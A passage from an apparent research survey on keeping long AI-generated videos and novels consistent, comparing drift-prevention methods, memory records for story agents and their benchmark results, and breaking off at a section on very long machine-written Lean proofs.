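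Chang and colleagues measured the decay in image quality by scoring each half-minute of three-minute videos. The baseline generates each clip from the last frames of the previous one, and their own system adds two remedies.

| Part of the video | Baseline | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 s | 0.609 | 0.667 |
| 30–60 s | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| 60–90 s | 0.480 | 0.650 |
| 90–120 s | 0.405 | 0.641 |
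| 120–150 s | 0.353 | 0.634 |
| 150–180 s | 0.308 | 0.614 |

The baseline lost half its score. It lost between 0.045 and 0.075 in each half-minute, and the losses didn't keep growing. With the remedies, the score fell by 8 per cent.

*Frame Context Packing and Drift Prevention in Next-Frame-Prediction Video Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why forgetting and accumulating errors are hard to fix together. A model remembers more if it attends to more of its past frames, but those frames contain its own errors, so it also copies errors faster. Hiding past frames or adding noise to them slows the copying, but also obscures details the model needs to keep a face the same.

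*Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (2025) compressed a model's memory of past frames in several ways and tested how often each version could reproduce an earlier scene. The versions that did this more often also lost picture quality faster, which fits this account.

### Which steps of generation do the damage

To find where the damage enters, Chang and colleagues took the diffusion process apart. At each step of removing noise, the network in effect makes an estimate of the finished clip. They showed that, in the standard recipe, the finished latent *z* is a weighted average of all these estimates:

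*z* = Σᵢ *d*ᵢ*ẑ*ᵢ, with Σᵢ *d*ᵢ = 1

Here *ẑ*ᵢ is the estimate at step *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the size of the step. Because the result is a simple sum, the researchers could turn each estimate into a video and look at it separately.

The early steps, when the clip is still mostly noise, settle the broad shapes and colours (low frequencies), and the late steps add fine texture (high frequencies). Most of the visible damage was oversharpening and excessive colour from the late steps, but the early steps also caused some colour error. The estimates from the middle steps were clean. Each new clip starts from these flaws and adds its own.

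The remedy is to drop the estimates at both ends and average the rest, which needs no extra training. This raised the image quality score from 0.587 to 0.620. Chang and colleagues then let the model attend to up to five earlier clips, which raised image quality to 0.662 and the score for keeping the main subject the same from 0.781 to 0.946.

Better memory improved the picture in this system, contrary to the trade-off, probably because of how the program chooses clips. It selects those whose prompts resemble the current one, and when several are equally relevant it takes the earliest, which has had the least time to decay. So which earlier clips a model uses may matter more than how many.

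### Training on an imperfect past

In the simplest form of training, a video model learns to continue real footage, but in use it continues footage it generated itself. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Several methods try to reduce it by deliberately degrading the training footage.

Diffusion Forcing, which Boyuan Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a video model with a separate noise level for each frame instead of the standard single level for the whole clip. The model learns to continue from noisy earlier frames, so small flaws in the frames it generates should affect later ones less.

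Self Forcing, by Xun Huang and colleagues (2025), trains a model by having it generate videos chunk by chunk from its own earlier chunks, just as it will in use. The method pushes the finished videos to resemble, as a group, those of a stronger teacher model, without requiring any single video to match a specific target.

*Cycle-World* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared systems of these kinds on VBench, a standard set of automatic scores. Quality, which includes steadiness and sharpness, makes up four fifths of the total score, and how well the video matches the prompt makes up one fifth.

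| System | Training method | Total at 5 s | Total at 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyReels-V2 | separate noise levels | 82.67 | 70.47 |
| Self Forcing | own output, 5-second clips | 84.31 | 71.86 |
| LongLive | own output, long videos | 83.72 | 82.62 |
| Cycle-World | own output, with a reverse check | 84.36 | 82.88 |

The systems score almost the same at five seconds but differ by 12 points at a minute. Self Forcing lost 8 points on quality and 31 on matching the prompt, so the main problem with its long videos was their content.

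Zhao and colleagues suggest that such results arise because training compares the model with its teacher only over windows of a few seconds. A window in which the jacket is orange throughout looks as real as one in which it is red, so training doesn't penalise the change. Ratings of short text answers similarly miss inconsistencies that appear only in longer text. LongLive reduces the problem by training on long sequences.

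Training this way takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate whole videos at every step. *Vorch-Director* uses a substitute that needs less. During training, it stores the errors in the model's estimates of clean clips, along with the noise level at which each error arose. It later adds errors from a similar noise level to the real footage that the model is continuing, leaving one second clean as an anchor. Matching errors by noise level is plausible, since errors in broad structure differ from errors in texture, but tests of how much the matching contributes are still to come.

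*Vorch-Director* also identifies a problem with the labels that models use to mark each frame's position in time. A model that learned only from short clips was never trained on the label for minute three. The system avoids this by restarting the count for every new segment.

Cycle-World adds a second model that runs backwards to reconstruct each chunk of video from the one after it. Training penalises a new chunk if the model can't reconstruct the previous one from it. If a cup vanishes from a table, for example, the new chunk no longer contains the information needed to restore the cup. The same check can correct chunks during generation.

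Su and colleagues prove that the check lowers a worst-case limit on the error, and that the advantage grows with length. In their measurements, however, the advantage didn't grow. Cycle-World's lead over LongLive, whose scores match those of the model they started from, shrank from 0.64 points at five seconds to 0.26 at a minute. Lowering the worst-case limit doesn't necessarily lower the typical error. Cycle-World improved more clearly on a test of everyday physics, where the score rose from 61.9 to 69.4, but that test used five-second clips.

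The premise that realistic footage must be reversible is doubtful for stories. An empty corridor doesn't show who has just left it, and a burnt letter can't be read from its ashes. Plots depend on events like these, though the premise may hold well enough over a fraction of a second.

### Holding on to the first frames

The opening frames are the only ones that inherit no errors, so many systems keep them available to the model throughout generation. *StableWorld* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps, based on a study of interactive world models, which generate video in response to a user's controls.

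Even in the easiest case, a scene in which nothing happens, the generated video eventually collapsed. Neighbouring frames differed only slightly, but the differences built up, so frames 10 or 20 apart differed much more. When the user moved to a new view after this drift had set in, the new view was degraded too. Collapse therefore starts within one persistent scene, where the model copies the same content over and over.

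Enlarging the model's memory from 9 frames to 36 and then 90 slowed the decay but took more computation. Always keeping the first three frames in the 9-frame memory also made later frames much steadier, so most of the benefit came from those clean early frames. But with those frames kept, the model failed to change scene when the user told it to.

StableWorld addresses this with a rule for which stored frames to delete. It matches landmarks such as corners between the oldest stored frame and later ones. If the view is the same, it deletes a later frame and keeps the old, cleaner one. If the view has changed, it deletes the old frames. Image quality scores rose by 7 to 10 points on three world models, and generation took only 1 or 2 per cent longer.

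Zhao and colleagues tackled the other drawback, which is that strong attention to the first frames freezes the video. Any attention weight that goes to the first chunk comes from the recent chunks, which carry the motion. When they trained the ordinary attention to look back harder, consistency rose more than in any other version, but movement fell by 36 per cent. They therefore gave the model an additional attention operation that sees only the first chunk, and added its result to the ordinary one:

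*y* = *y*₍recent₎ + *γ* *w* *y*₍first₎

The strength *γ* is fixed, but the model learns to set the gate *w*, between 0 and 1, for each part of the picture. The gate should be high for an astronaut who has been in view from the start and close to 0 for someone who walks in later, so that the model doesn't give the newcomer the first astronaut's appearance.

Training used a teacher model that outlines the main subject and tracks the background with existing software, and lets each region of a new frame use information only from the same region of the opening frames. The final model learned to imitate the teacher without the software.

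They also repair the stored memory. For each stored value *V* that matches something in the first chunk, with value *V*₀, the program computes

*V*′ = *V* + *w*(*V*₀ − *V*)

and uses *V*′ in its place. It corrects only the older of the two recent chunks, because correcting the newest one made the video flicker. On a measure of how closely the subject in the last 20 seconds of a minute resembles the first frame, the extra attention alone gained 0.044, the repair alone 0.034 and both together 0.097, with as much movement as LongLive.

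*TokenTrim* (Shaulov, Shaar and colleagues, 2026) deletes suspect memory instead of repairing it. It compares each new chunk of video with the previous one, position by position, and averages the largest differences. If the average is more than two standard deviations above its usual level, it removes those positions from the memory and generates the chunk again, once. The method needs no training, and viewers in the paper's study preferred its results. But a legitimate sudden change, such as an explosion, could also trigger the deletion.

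### Two hours of video

Reference Forcing produced example videos two hours long, in which the subject and background still resembled the first frame at the end. Earlier methods attempted far shorter videos in these comparisons. The two-hour videos are only demonstrations, because the systematic tests stopped at two minutes. In those tests, after the first five seconds, the subject lost about 30 per cent less of its likeness to the first frame than it did with LongLive.

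Seven people compared pairs of one-minute videos and chose Reference Forcing for consistency 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, used as a judge model, chose it 71 per cent of the time. When the rival method was Deep Forcing, the people chose Reference Forcing for consistency in 87 per cent of pairs, but the model did so in only 39 per cent. Judge models evidently have trouble with long videos as well as long texts.

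The method uses only the opening frames as its reference, which limits its use for fiction. A character who first appears in minute ten has no reference, and a two-hour video that stays faithful to its first frame stays in one setting. Scenes with several similar people also remain difficult.

### When a still picture scores best

VBench measures consistency by comparing each frame with the first frame and the previous one, so a photograph shown for a minute would get a perfect consistency score. *CaC* (2026), a paper on models that score video, warns that nearly static videos earn high consistency scores. *Enhancing Autoregressive Video Generation via Representation Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes the same point and adds that a high movement score doesn't mean the movement is plausible.

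StableWorld shows that the score can be misleading. Yang and colleagues compared three world models with and without their fix, and asked 20 people which videos were more consistent over time.

| World model | Subject consistency, original | Subject consistency, StableWorld | Votes for StableWorld on consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 96.49 | 97.02 | 87.5% |
| Open-Oasis | 98.92 | 98.63 | 94.6% |
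| Hunyuan-GameCraft 1.0 | 97.21 | 97.08 | 96.4% |

On two of the three, the automatic score was slightly better for the version that nearly everyone rejected. Yang and colleagues explain that a collapsed video tends to be almost motionless, which keeps the score steady.

The movement score has the opposite fault. Zhao and colleagues point out that it can count a gradual change in a subject's appearance as motion, so a video can score higher because it is deteriorating. They therefore used a different measure of movement in their analysis.

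Even better measures of appearance would not measure the world state. Suppose Anna tears her coat climbing a fence. The coat should stay torn until somebody mends it, but a system that pulls her appearance back towards the first frame would tend to show it undamaged again. Keeping her appearance consistent conflicts here with keeping events consistent, and none of these scores would count the undamaged coat as an error. Similarly, the interactive narrators that let little happen in the story scored well because they avoided contradictions.

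### Several shots

Feature films consist mostly of short shots, and a generator can start afresh from clean images at each cut. Chang and colleagues left multi-shot video out of their study because restarting makes it less prone to error accumulation. But cuts require more memory, because the model has to recreate people and places that the previous shot may not have shown.

*Vorch-Director* tests this with 16 cases, each about three minutes long and made up of 22 shots, in which characters speak and the setting changes. The model receives reference images of each character and a written prompt for every shot. One score averages how closely a character's later appearances resemble the first clear view of that character. Another compares only shots that aren't next to each other, and a third measures how well each shot matches its prompt.

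| System | Likeness to first appearance | Likeness between separated shots | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorch-Director | 0.503 | 0.605 | 0.217 |
| StoryMem | 0.428 | 0.650 | 0.227 |
| JoyAI-Echo | 0.403 | 0.462 | 0.250 |
| Memento | 0.391 | 0.598 | 0.230 |
| HoloCine | 0.365 | 0.371 | 0.221 |

Vorch-Director kept its characters closest to their first appearance. Its lead was larger on ST-Bench, an existing benchmark of 30 stories with about 10 shots each, where it scored 0.657 on the same measure and the best rival scored 0.403. The lower score for 22 shots suggests that characters change more in longer videos, although the stories also differ.

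Its shots matched their prompts least well, in this test and in every other comparison the paper reports. The differences are small, but they fit a familiar pattern in which a system stays consistent by following less of the script. Memento is a clearer example. In one three-minute story, the script moved on to a car and then a skyline, but Memento's video stayed in the archive room where the story began.

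The scores can be misleading. By the end of that same story, StoryMem's picture had dissolved almost entirely into coloured noise, yet StoryMem has the table's best score for likeness between separated shots and a higher image-quality score than Vorch-Director. *Vorch-Director* attributes part of its rivals' advantage to their videos having less movement. The score for separated shots is meant to show whether a character still looks the same after leaving and returning, but it also includes characters who never left.

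None of the measures tests whether one event leads to the next. The plot comes entirely from the 22 prompts, so a film can follow the outline of an escape without showing its consequences. Dialogue could explain some of the causes, but the two systems that generate sound scored only 0.07 out of 1 for speaking the scripted words correctly. For now, a video model illustrates a plot that someone else has planned, so any weaknesses in the script carry over to the film.

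### Worlds that a user can explore

Interactive world models can't depend on a script, because the user decides what happens next. Google DeepMind's Genie showed that a model could learn playable environments from internet videos of games. Genie 2 and Genie 3 generate more capable worlds in real time, according to *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (2026). That paper presents ABot-World-0, which runs on one high-end consumer graphics card, produces up to 16 frames a second and takes 1.2 seconds to respond to a key press.

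The model's developers trained it on long stretches of its own output to limit decay, with a teacher model that also handles long sequences. Stored reference images keep the user's character looking the same. Keeping the surroundings consistent is harder, because the model attends only to a limited stretch of recent video.

The simplest test of a model's memory is to return to a place it has already shown. Suppose a player leaves a kitchen, spends two minutes in the garden and comes back. If the kitchen is no longer in memory, the model has to generate a new one. StableWorld deletes old views when the scene changes to stop errors from spreading, which makes this more likely.

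Some world models, such as WorldMem, index stored frames by camera viewpoint, so that when the player turns back to a kitchen, the program retrieves what it looked like from there. This works if the room hasn't changed. But if the player left a pan on the fire two minutes ago, the stored frames show the pan as it was then, while the kitchen should now be full of smoke. To work out what has happened since, a model needs a representation of the world's state and of how that state changes off screen.

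### How film-makers put longer works together

The leading commercial systems make longer clips than research models do. Seedance 2.5 can make 30-second clips, twice its predecessor's limit, and extensions can bring a video to several minutes, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Google's November 2026 model makes 15-second clips (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026), 50 per cent longer than before (Oberoi, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). OpenAI's Sora had by then been closed for about half a year, and OpenAI seemed to be preparing to bring it back, according to DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026).

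A 90-minute film would need at least 180 runs of Seedance. If each clip had a 95 per cent chance of being usable, the chance that all 180 were usable first time would be about 1 in 10,000. But a film-maker who checks each clip and replaces only the bad ones would need about 190 runs on average. Because the film-maker catches each error before the next clip can inherit it, the number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the film.

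DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型*, a November 2026 comparison of four commercial models, reports that creators complain of a lead actor whose face changes from one shot to the next, and that users can't afford to keep generating videos until they get a good one. Its author spent about 100 yuan testing a few videos.

Reference material reduces the number of failures. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips at once, so a film-maker can supply pictures of every main character and location for each shot. ByteDance presents video extension as an alternative to the older method of splitting a story into clips, splicing them and repairing the joins.

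Since mid-2026, general-purpose models have offered another way to make videos. Claude Opus 5.5 can make a promotional video by writing the animation code, finding material and adding a voice. GPT-6 Astra can operate the 3D programs Blender and Unreal Engine. DoNews describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra produced a finished YouTube video from one open-ended instruction, including the research, script, narration, digital presenter and editing.

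Videos made from code or three-dimensional scenes avoid much of the drift, because the state of the world is stored outside the model. Anna's coat is an object in a file with a colour value, and it stays the same colour until someone changes that value. If she tears it, the torn version can replace the old one in every later scene. So far, creators use the code-based method mostly for motion graphics, explanatory videos and small games, where viewers don't expect a convincing human face.

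## Which methods make long stories more consistent?

Most methods that researchers have tried leave the language model unchanged and add a program that controls what its context window holds before each new passage. Such a program can store facts about the story separately from the text and look them up before adding to it. The methods differ mainly in what the program stores and how it selects what the model reads.

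| Method | What the program stores | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | A plan of events, made in advance | The plan, or the part due next |
| Rolling summary | Free text, rewritten after each chapter | The whole summary |
| Knowledge graph | Short statements that link people, things and events | Statements that the program picks by matching names |
| Structured record | Separate entries for characters, events and open promises | The whole record |
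| Look-up | Every earlier chapter | Passages that the model asks for |
| Checking and repair | Conditions that a draft must meet | A list of violations, after the first draft |

### Outlines

Neural outline methods began with very short stories. Plan-and-Write, a 2019 system by Lili Yao and colleagues, turned a title into an ordered list of words and then wrote a story from the list, according to *COMPASS* (2022), a paper on software for novelists. Its stories were about five sentences long.

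*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. The program first generates a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline. Before each passage, it assembles a prompt from the outline, the relevant character descriptions, a summary of recent events and the last passage word for word. GPT-3 writes several continuations, and the program keeps the one that two smaller models rate best for coherence and relevance. Readers judged 60 per cent of these stories coherent, compared with 46 per cent of stories that GPT-3 wrote from the premise and a window of recent text.

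The team then removed one part at a time. Without the outline, the share of coherent stories was 47 per cent, against 63 for the full system in the same comparison. Without the choice between continuations, it was 42 per cent against 56. A third part kept a dictionary of each character's attributes, such as age and occupation, and edited any new passage that contradicted an entry. Removing it made no real difference (60 per cent against 57). Its contradiction detector was poor, scoring 0.684 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it sometimes flagged attributes that had legitimately changed.

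Two months later, *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) expanded the outline into a three-level tree in which each item had its own setting and characters. While the main model wrote, a small model raised the probability of tokens that fit the current item, and raised it more the longer the text failed to cover that item. The stories averaged about 3,500 words. Readers judged passages coherent 22.5 percentage points more often than those from the earlier system. But they compared passages of only 1,000 to 1,500 words, so the test could hardly detect inconsistencies between a story's beginning and end.

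These experiments are good evidence that GPT-3's stories were less coherent because it had no plan, but they don't show that a plan prevents contradictions. An outline cannot contain Dr Vale's year of birth if the model invents it in chapter 13. Later systems therefore combine an outline with some kind of memory. *STORYTELLER* (2025), for example, holds the model to a fixed list of plot points and supplies the previous chapter's text to keep the style consistent.

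### Summaries and graphs

Wan and Chen compared the single call, the rolling summary and three programs on 10,000-word stories. StoryWriter divides planning, writing and criticism between several copies of the model and passes on a compressed history. DOME, described in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (2024), starts with a rough outline, fills in the detail as it writes, and stores the story as a graph of facts with times attached. NstAgent is Wan and Chen's own agent.

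| Method | Contradictions per 10,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Contradictions per 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna | Model calls per story | Cost per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 9.29 | 7.96 | 2 | $0.02 |
| Rolling summary | 9.17 | 6.65 | 40 | $0.19 |
| StoryWriter | 11.80 | 7.68 | 26 | $0.07 |
| DOME | 16.77 | 11.42 | 3,501 | $0.76 |
| NstAgent | 6.39 | 6.83 | 68 | $0.17 |

The calls and costs are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On that model, the rolling summary did no better than a single call, which keeps every earlier sentence in the context window. This suggests that lost text is unlikely to be the main cause of contradictions at this length. The comparison is imperfect because the summary method also used an outline and wrote one chapter at a time, which may have made up for the text it dropped.

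DOME's graph would hold a statement such as "Anna gave the ring to her brother", along with when it happened. Before a new chapter, the program retrieves statements that mention the people and things in the plan. If the plan for chapter 30 is only that Anna waits at a station, the program may return a dozen other facts about her and leave out the ring, and the model has no way to retrieve more.

The DOME paper reports large improvements over earlier systems, but later tests of DOME are mixed. *ConWriter* tested it with three models at three story lengths and found fewer contradictions than in stories written in a single call in five of the nine cases, and more in the other four. Wan and Chen got a poor result, but they ran only 20 prompts and had to adapt the released program, and their changes may be partly responsible. They counted about 3,500 model calls per story, most of them to maintain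 the graph, while *ConWriter* counted 32 with the same model and a similar length, so the two studies almost certainly ran different sets of components.

### One chapter with a structured record

NstAgent replaces the free-text summary with a three-part record. The first part is a snapshot of each character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. The other two are the lists of past events and open promises that the model keeps as it writes.

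Suppose the agent is writing Anna's story as a novel of 100,000 words in 40 chapters. It plans once, going from a premise of about 300 words to a synopsis, a division into acts and an outline with a title, description and target length for each chapter. The outline then stays fixed. Chapter 30 proceeds like this:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, the whole outline, the current record and the description of chapter 30. It sends no earlier chapters.
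2. The model may read up to three earlier chapters in full and run up to five keyword searches. Each search returns the eight best-matching passages, which are about three sentences long.
3. The model writes the chapter. The program counts the words and rejects any draft that is more than 20 per cent off target.
4. The model may correct factual errors in this chapter or an earlier one.
5. The model updates the record once. It replaces the snapshot of every character whose situation has changed, adds events and promises, and strikes out the promises that the chapter has kept.

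If the record is correct, the brother's snapshot lists the ring among his possessions, and the model has this information before it writes what Anna turns on her finger. If the snapshot omits the ring, the model can still search for the word "ring", but only if it starts the search itself.

For one finished story of 110,700 words, the record listed 17 characters, 153 past events and six open promises in about 18,500 words, a sixth of the story's length.

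One of Wan and Chen's cases shows why separate entries help. A prophecy-stone sings whenever its owner meets one of the chosen heroes, and it sings in chapters 2 and 3. As the model repeatedly rewrote the rolling summary, the singing became "pulsing" and "humming", and chapter 8 then described the stone as singing for the first time since an event before both meetings. The summary was 2,644 words long by then, so the fact was lost through paraphrase rather than lack of space. NstAgent had stored each meeting as its own entry, which later updates did not change.

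### Results up to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen compared NstAgent with the rolling summary on the same prompts and outlines because only the rolling summary could run unchanged at every length. The table gives NstAgent's contradictions per 10,000 words and the average difference from the rolling summary on the same prompt.

| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Difference from summary | GPT-5.6 Luna | Difference from summary |
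|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.39 | −2.78 | 6.83 | +0.17 |
| 20,000 | 8.35 | −2.57 | 7.70 | −1.27 |
| 50,000 | 8.91 | −2.59 | 7.69 | −1.40 |
| 100,000 | 7.24 | −4.58 | 7.22 | −2.15 |

At 100,000 words, the summary's densities were 11.82 and 9.37, so the record reduced contradictions by 39 per cent on one model and 23 per cent on the other. With GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words, the two methods did equally well. Wan and Chen suggest that a strong model can fit most of what matters in a short story into a summary. The record's advantage with Luna at 100,000 words is also less certain. When they counted kinds of error instead of individual errors, the difference shrank to 0.88 and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

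To separate the record from the look-up tools, they removed each in turn from the 20,000-word stories on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 8.35 |
| No record, tools kept | 9.40 |
| No look-up or correction, record kept | 9.79 |
| Rolling summary | 10.92 |

Compared with the summary, the tools alone reduced contradictions by 1.52 per 10,000 words, the record alone by 1.13, and the two together by 2.57. The combined reduction is close to the sum of the separate ones, which suggests that the tools and the record prevent different errors. Without the tools, the model got more facts and dates wrong, since those depend on the exact words of an earlier chapter. Without the record, it read and searched far more often (53 times per story instead of 31) and still left more plot threads unresolved, because it can search for a thread only if it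 remembers that there was one.

The record gives the model facts without a search, so the model depends less on knowing when to look back. GPT-5.6 Luna benefited from the record even though it ran fewer than two searches in a 100,000-word novel.

The record costs about the same as a summary. A 100,000-word story on DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $1.32 with NstAgent and $1.39 with the rolling summary, and NstAgent's price per 10,000 words stayed between 13 and 17 cents at every length. This depends on a discount for repeated text, because NstAgent resends the growing record at every turn and the provider charges about a thirtieth of the usual price for the repeated part. At full price, the story would cost $2.28.

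### When the record is wrong

Among the 10,000-word stories by GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent did worst relative to the summary on a horror story about a priest. In the opening chapter, the bishop who orders an exorcism is called Armitage. Four chapters later the model called him Haldane, and after that chapter it entered the new name in the record. Every later chapter then had the wrong name in its prompt, and the name Armitage never reappeared. The judge found 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the summary version, where the model never renamed anyone.

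A structured record preserves a wrong fact as well as a right one. Errors can still accumulate, but they are easier to repair because each mistake sits in one identifiable entry. Wan and Chen propose comparing each new entry with the earlier chapters before the program accepts it. Their agent doesn't do this, and GPT-5.6 Luna made little use of the tools that would have let it check for itself while writing its stories.

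### Checking each scene before accepting it

ConWriter checks each scene against its memory before writing it. It treats a scene much as the planner IPOCL treated an action. The model first lists what must already be true, what the scene has to bring about and what it must not change. For example, if the plan calls for Anna to sell the ring, she must already have it. If the memory shows that her brother has it, the program marks the scene as infeasible.

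After the draft, the program adds up the violations:

*V* = *V*₍pre₎ + *V*₍post₎ + *V*₍forbid₎ + *V*₍facet₎

The terms of *V* count contradicted preconditions, missing changes, forbidden changes, and errors in broader categories such as timeline and characterization. The program accepts the scene only if *V* is zero. Otherwise the model rewrites just the offending sentences and resubmits the scene, up to a fixed number of attempts. Only accepted scenes update the memory, so a mistake that the check catches never becomes input to the next scene. If every attempt fails, the scene is left out of the story.

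ConWriter also follows the suggestion to check uncertain passages more closely. When the provider reveals the model's token probabilities, the program uses them to identify risky scenes and check them more. Otherwise, it uses a rough substitute based on word variety and punctuation density.

The tests covered 20 prompts at each of three minimum lengths. The densities below are averages over three models, with o4-mini as the judge, so they can't be compared with Wan and Chen's.

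| Minimum length in words | Single call | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

ConWriter had the lowest average error density at every length, but its advantage fell from 86 per cent at 3,000 words to 51 per cent at 12,000, while NstAgent's grew. These averages come from very small counts. At 3,000 words on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ConWriter's density of 0.13 means about one detected error in all 20 stories, compared with roughly ten for the single call. ConWriter also checks its drafts for the same five categories of error that the judge later counts, which helps its score more than it might help a reader.

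Removing the memory, the checks or the uncertainty signal raised the density from 0.13 to between 0.55 and 0.75. The reduced versions' stories were also about twice as long as the full version's, so length may explain part of the difference. Every version that repairs a scene also keeps the bad draft out of memory, so the experiment can't show how many later errors keeping the draft out prevented.

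GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, had the most trouble with the correction process. It improved from 0.31 to 0.07 at 3,000 words, but at 6,000 and 12,000 words the process didn't reliably finish. When there were many violations, the model sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but missed the required length. With its checks, ConWriter also used 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct generation on a sample of five prompts, depending on the model.

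### Characters as separate agents

MAGNET, the system in *From Personas to Plot*, builds the plot from what the characters try to do, without an outline. The user supplies a goal and a description of each character. At each step, one model proposes an action for every character, a critic rejects actions that are vague, repetitive or out of character, and a narrator picks some of the rest and writes the next paragraph. The program then updates a table of facts with only the changes from the chosen actions. For example, when a character called Lucia reveals a hidden letter, the entry for holding back evidence changes from true to false.

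The researchers noticed that actions became repetitive after about 15 steps, so the program replaces any goal the characters haven't reached by then. Goals began to repeat after about 40 steps, so the program moves the story into a new domain every 40 steps. It plans as the story goes along, without a predetermined ending.

An early version of the paper included ATLAS, a program for finding contradictions. ATLAS builds a graph of the events, people, places and objects in each scene, has a model propose clashes with earlier scenes, and then checks each proposal against the text. The team tested it on three screenplays with planted errors, 40 of which a human annotator had confirmed. Using GPT-5.4, ATLAS found 32 of the 40 and raised three false alarms, while GPT-5.4 reading the screenplays without ATLAS found 31 and raised six. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, ATLAS found 11 and reading alone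 found 9. The graph helped a little, but much less than using the larger model did.

In 20-page stories, ATLAS found no contradictions for MAGNET, a single model, or IBSEN, an older multi-agent system. In 100-page stories, it found 6 for MAGNET, 12 for the single model and 11 for IBSEN. These counts come from only one story per method, so the evidence is close to anecdotal.

The team also used a model as an editor, which commented on each story as a whole, on five random scenes and on five random sentences. At 100 pages it made 82 comments on MAGNET's story and 123 on the single model's. That is a reduction of 41 comments, or 33 per cent, though the abstract gives it as 41 per cent. A person who checked 75 of the editor's comments on a 20-page story agreed with 69. This suggests the comments were mostly fair, but the check didn't measure what the editor missed.

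The revised paper drops ATLAS, compares MAGNET with StoryBox and StoryWriter, and averages results over five stories per length. At 100 pages, the editor made about 14 story-level comments on MAGNET's stories and about 29 on each rival's. But it gave the same MAGNET stories a lower score, 80.0 out of 100, than StoryBox's (86.2) or the single model's (81.5). The rivals also wrote their prose with GPT-5.4 while MAGNET relied on Anthropic's models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the writing model.

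Removing MAGNET's table of facts raised the number of editor comments on 20-page stories from 84 to 117. About 30 of the 33 additional comments concerned single scenes, where the editor checks whether a scene has a goal, a conflict and an outcome and whether the story needs it. Comments on whole stories, which include logical consistency, rose from 16.5 to 20.5, well within the variation between stories. The table seems to have helped the characters find something worthwhile to do, but the evidence that this explicit record prevented contradictions is weaker. MAGNET is also expensive, at about $30 for 100 pages, or about $10 per 10,000 words if a page holds 300 words. Much of the cost difference from NstAgent comes from the prices of the models.

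### The errors that remain

Even with NstAgent, Wan and Chen's judge found about seven contradictions per 10,000 words in novels. The true number is lower because the judge tends to count one mistake under several categories, but on either model, novels written with NstAgent still had more than half as many errors as those written with the summary.

Most of the remaining errors are of kinds the record wasn't designed to track. In the 100,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, contradictory memories fell from 2.09 to 1.05 per 10,000 words, but geographical errors stayed at 0.58 and conflicting durations fell only from 1.08 to 0.93. A snapshot has a field for a character's possessions, but none for the layout of a town or the number of days since the murder. Mismatched quantities were the most common remaining error, at 1.38. More fields might reduce these errors, but they would make the record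 longer and add more entries that could be wrong.

Record-keeping also can't make up for a weak model. When Wan and Chen ran the same agent on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the density was 15.6. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, using three judge models to reward each chapter for its consistency, its writing and the accuracy of its update to the record. After 48 steps the density was 12.1. This was one training run, tested on 20 prompts, and the density rose slightly before it fell. Still, the result suggests that developers can train record-keeping directly, and a chapter is short enough to score.

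The judge shares a model family with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so these figures aren't a safe basis for ranking that writer against GPT-5.6 Luna. The overlap matters less for comparing the methods, because the agent and the rolling summary used the same writer each time. The same judge also scored literary quality, giving the agent's novels 9.20 and 9.24 out of 10 and the summary's 8.96 and 9.06. Wan and Chen had no human readers, so nobody knows whether a person reading both versions of a novel would notice that one lacked the other's contradictions, or would prefer it.

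## Why do very long proofs and programs hold together?

Even with a structured record of the story, Wan and Chen's agent left about seven contradictions in every 10,000 words of a novel. Yet in the autumn of 2026, language models wrote mathematical proofs hundreds of times longer than any novel, and software that checked every step found no errors. So length alone doesn't make models incoherent, and proofs and programs must have something that novels lack.

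### Four very long works

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a program can check each step. It fills 175,187 files and about 17.4 million lines.

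A day later, Lean's users and developers certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in his own check, every file compiled and two separately written checking programs accepted the whole proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

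At ten tokens a line, the original proof would be as long as 1,300 novels. It would fill a million-token context window 174 times, so no model had more than a small fraction of it in context at once.

Three more projects started from work that people had already finished. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents in formalising, or rewriting in Lean, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem under one researcher. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust.

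| Project | Starting point | Result | Time |
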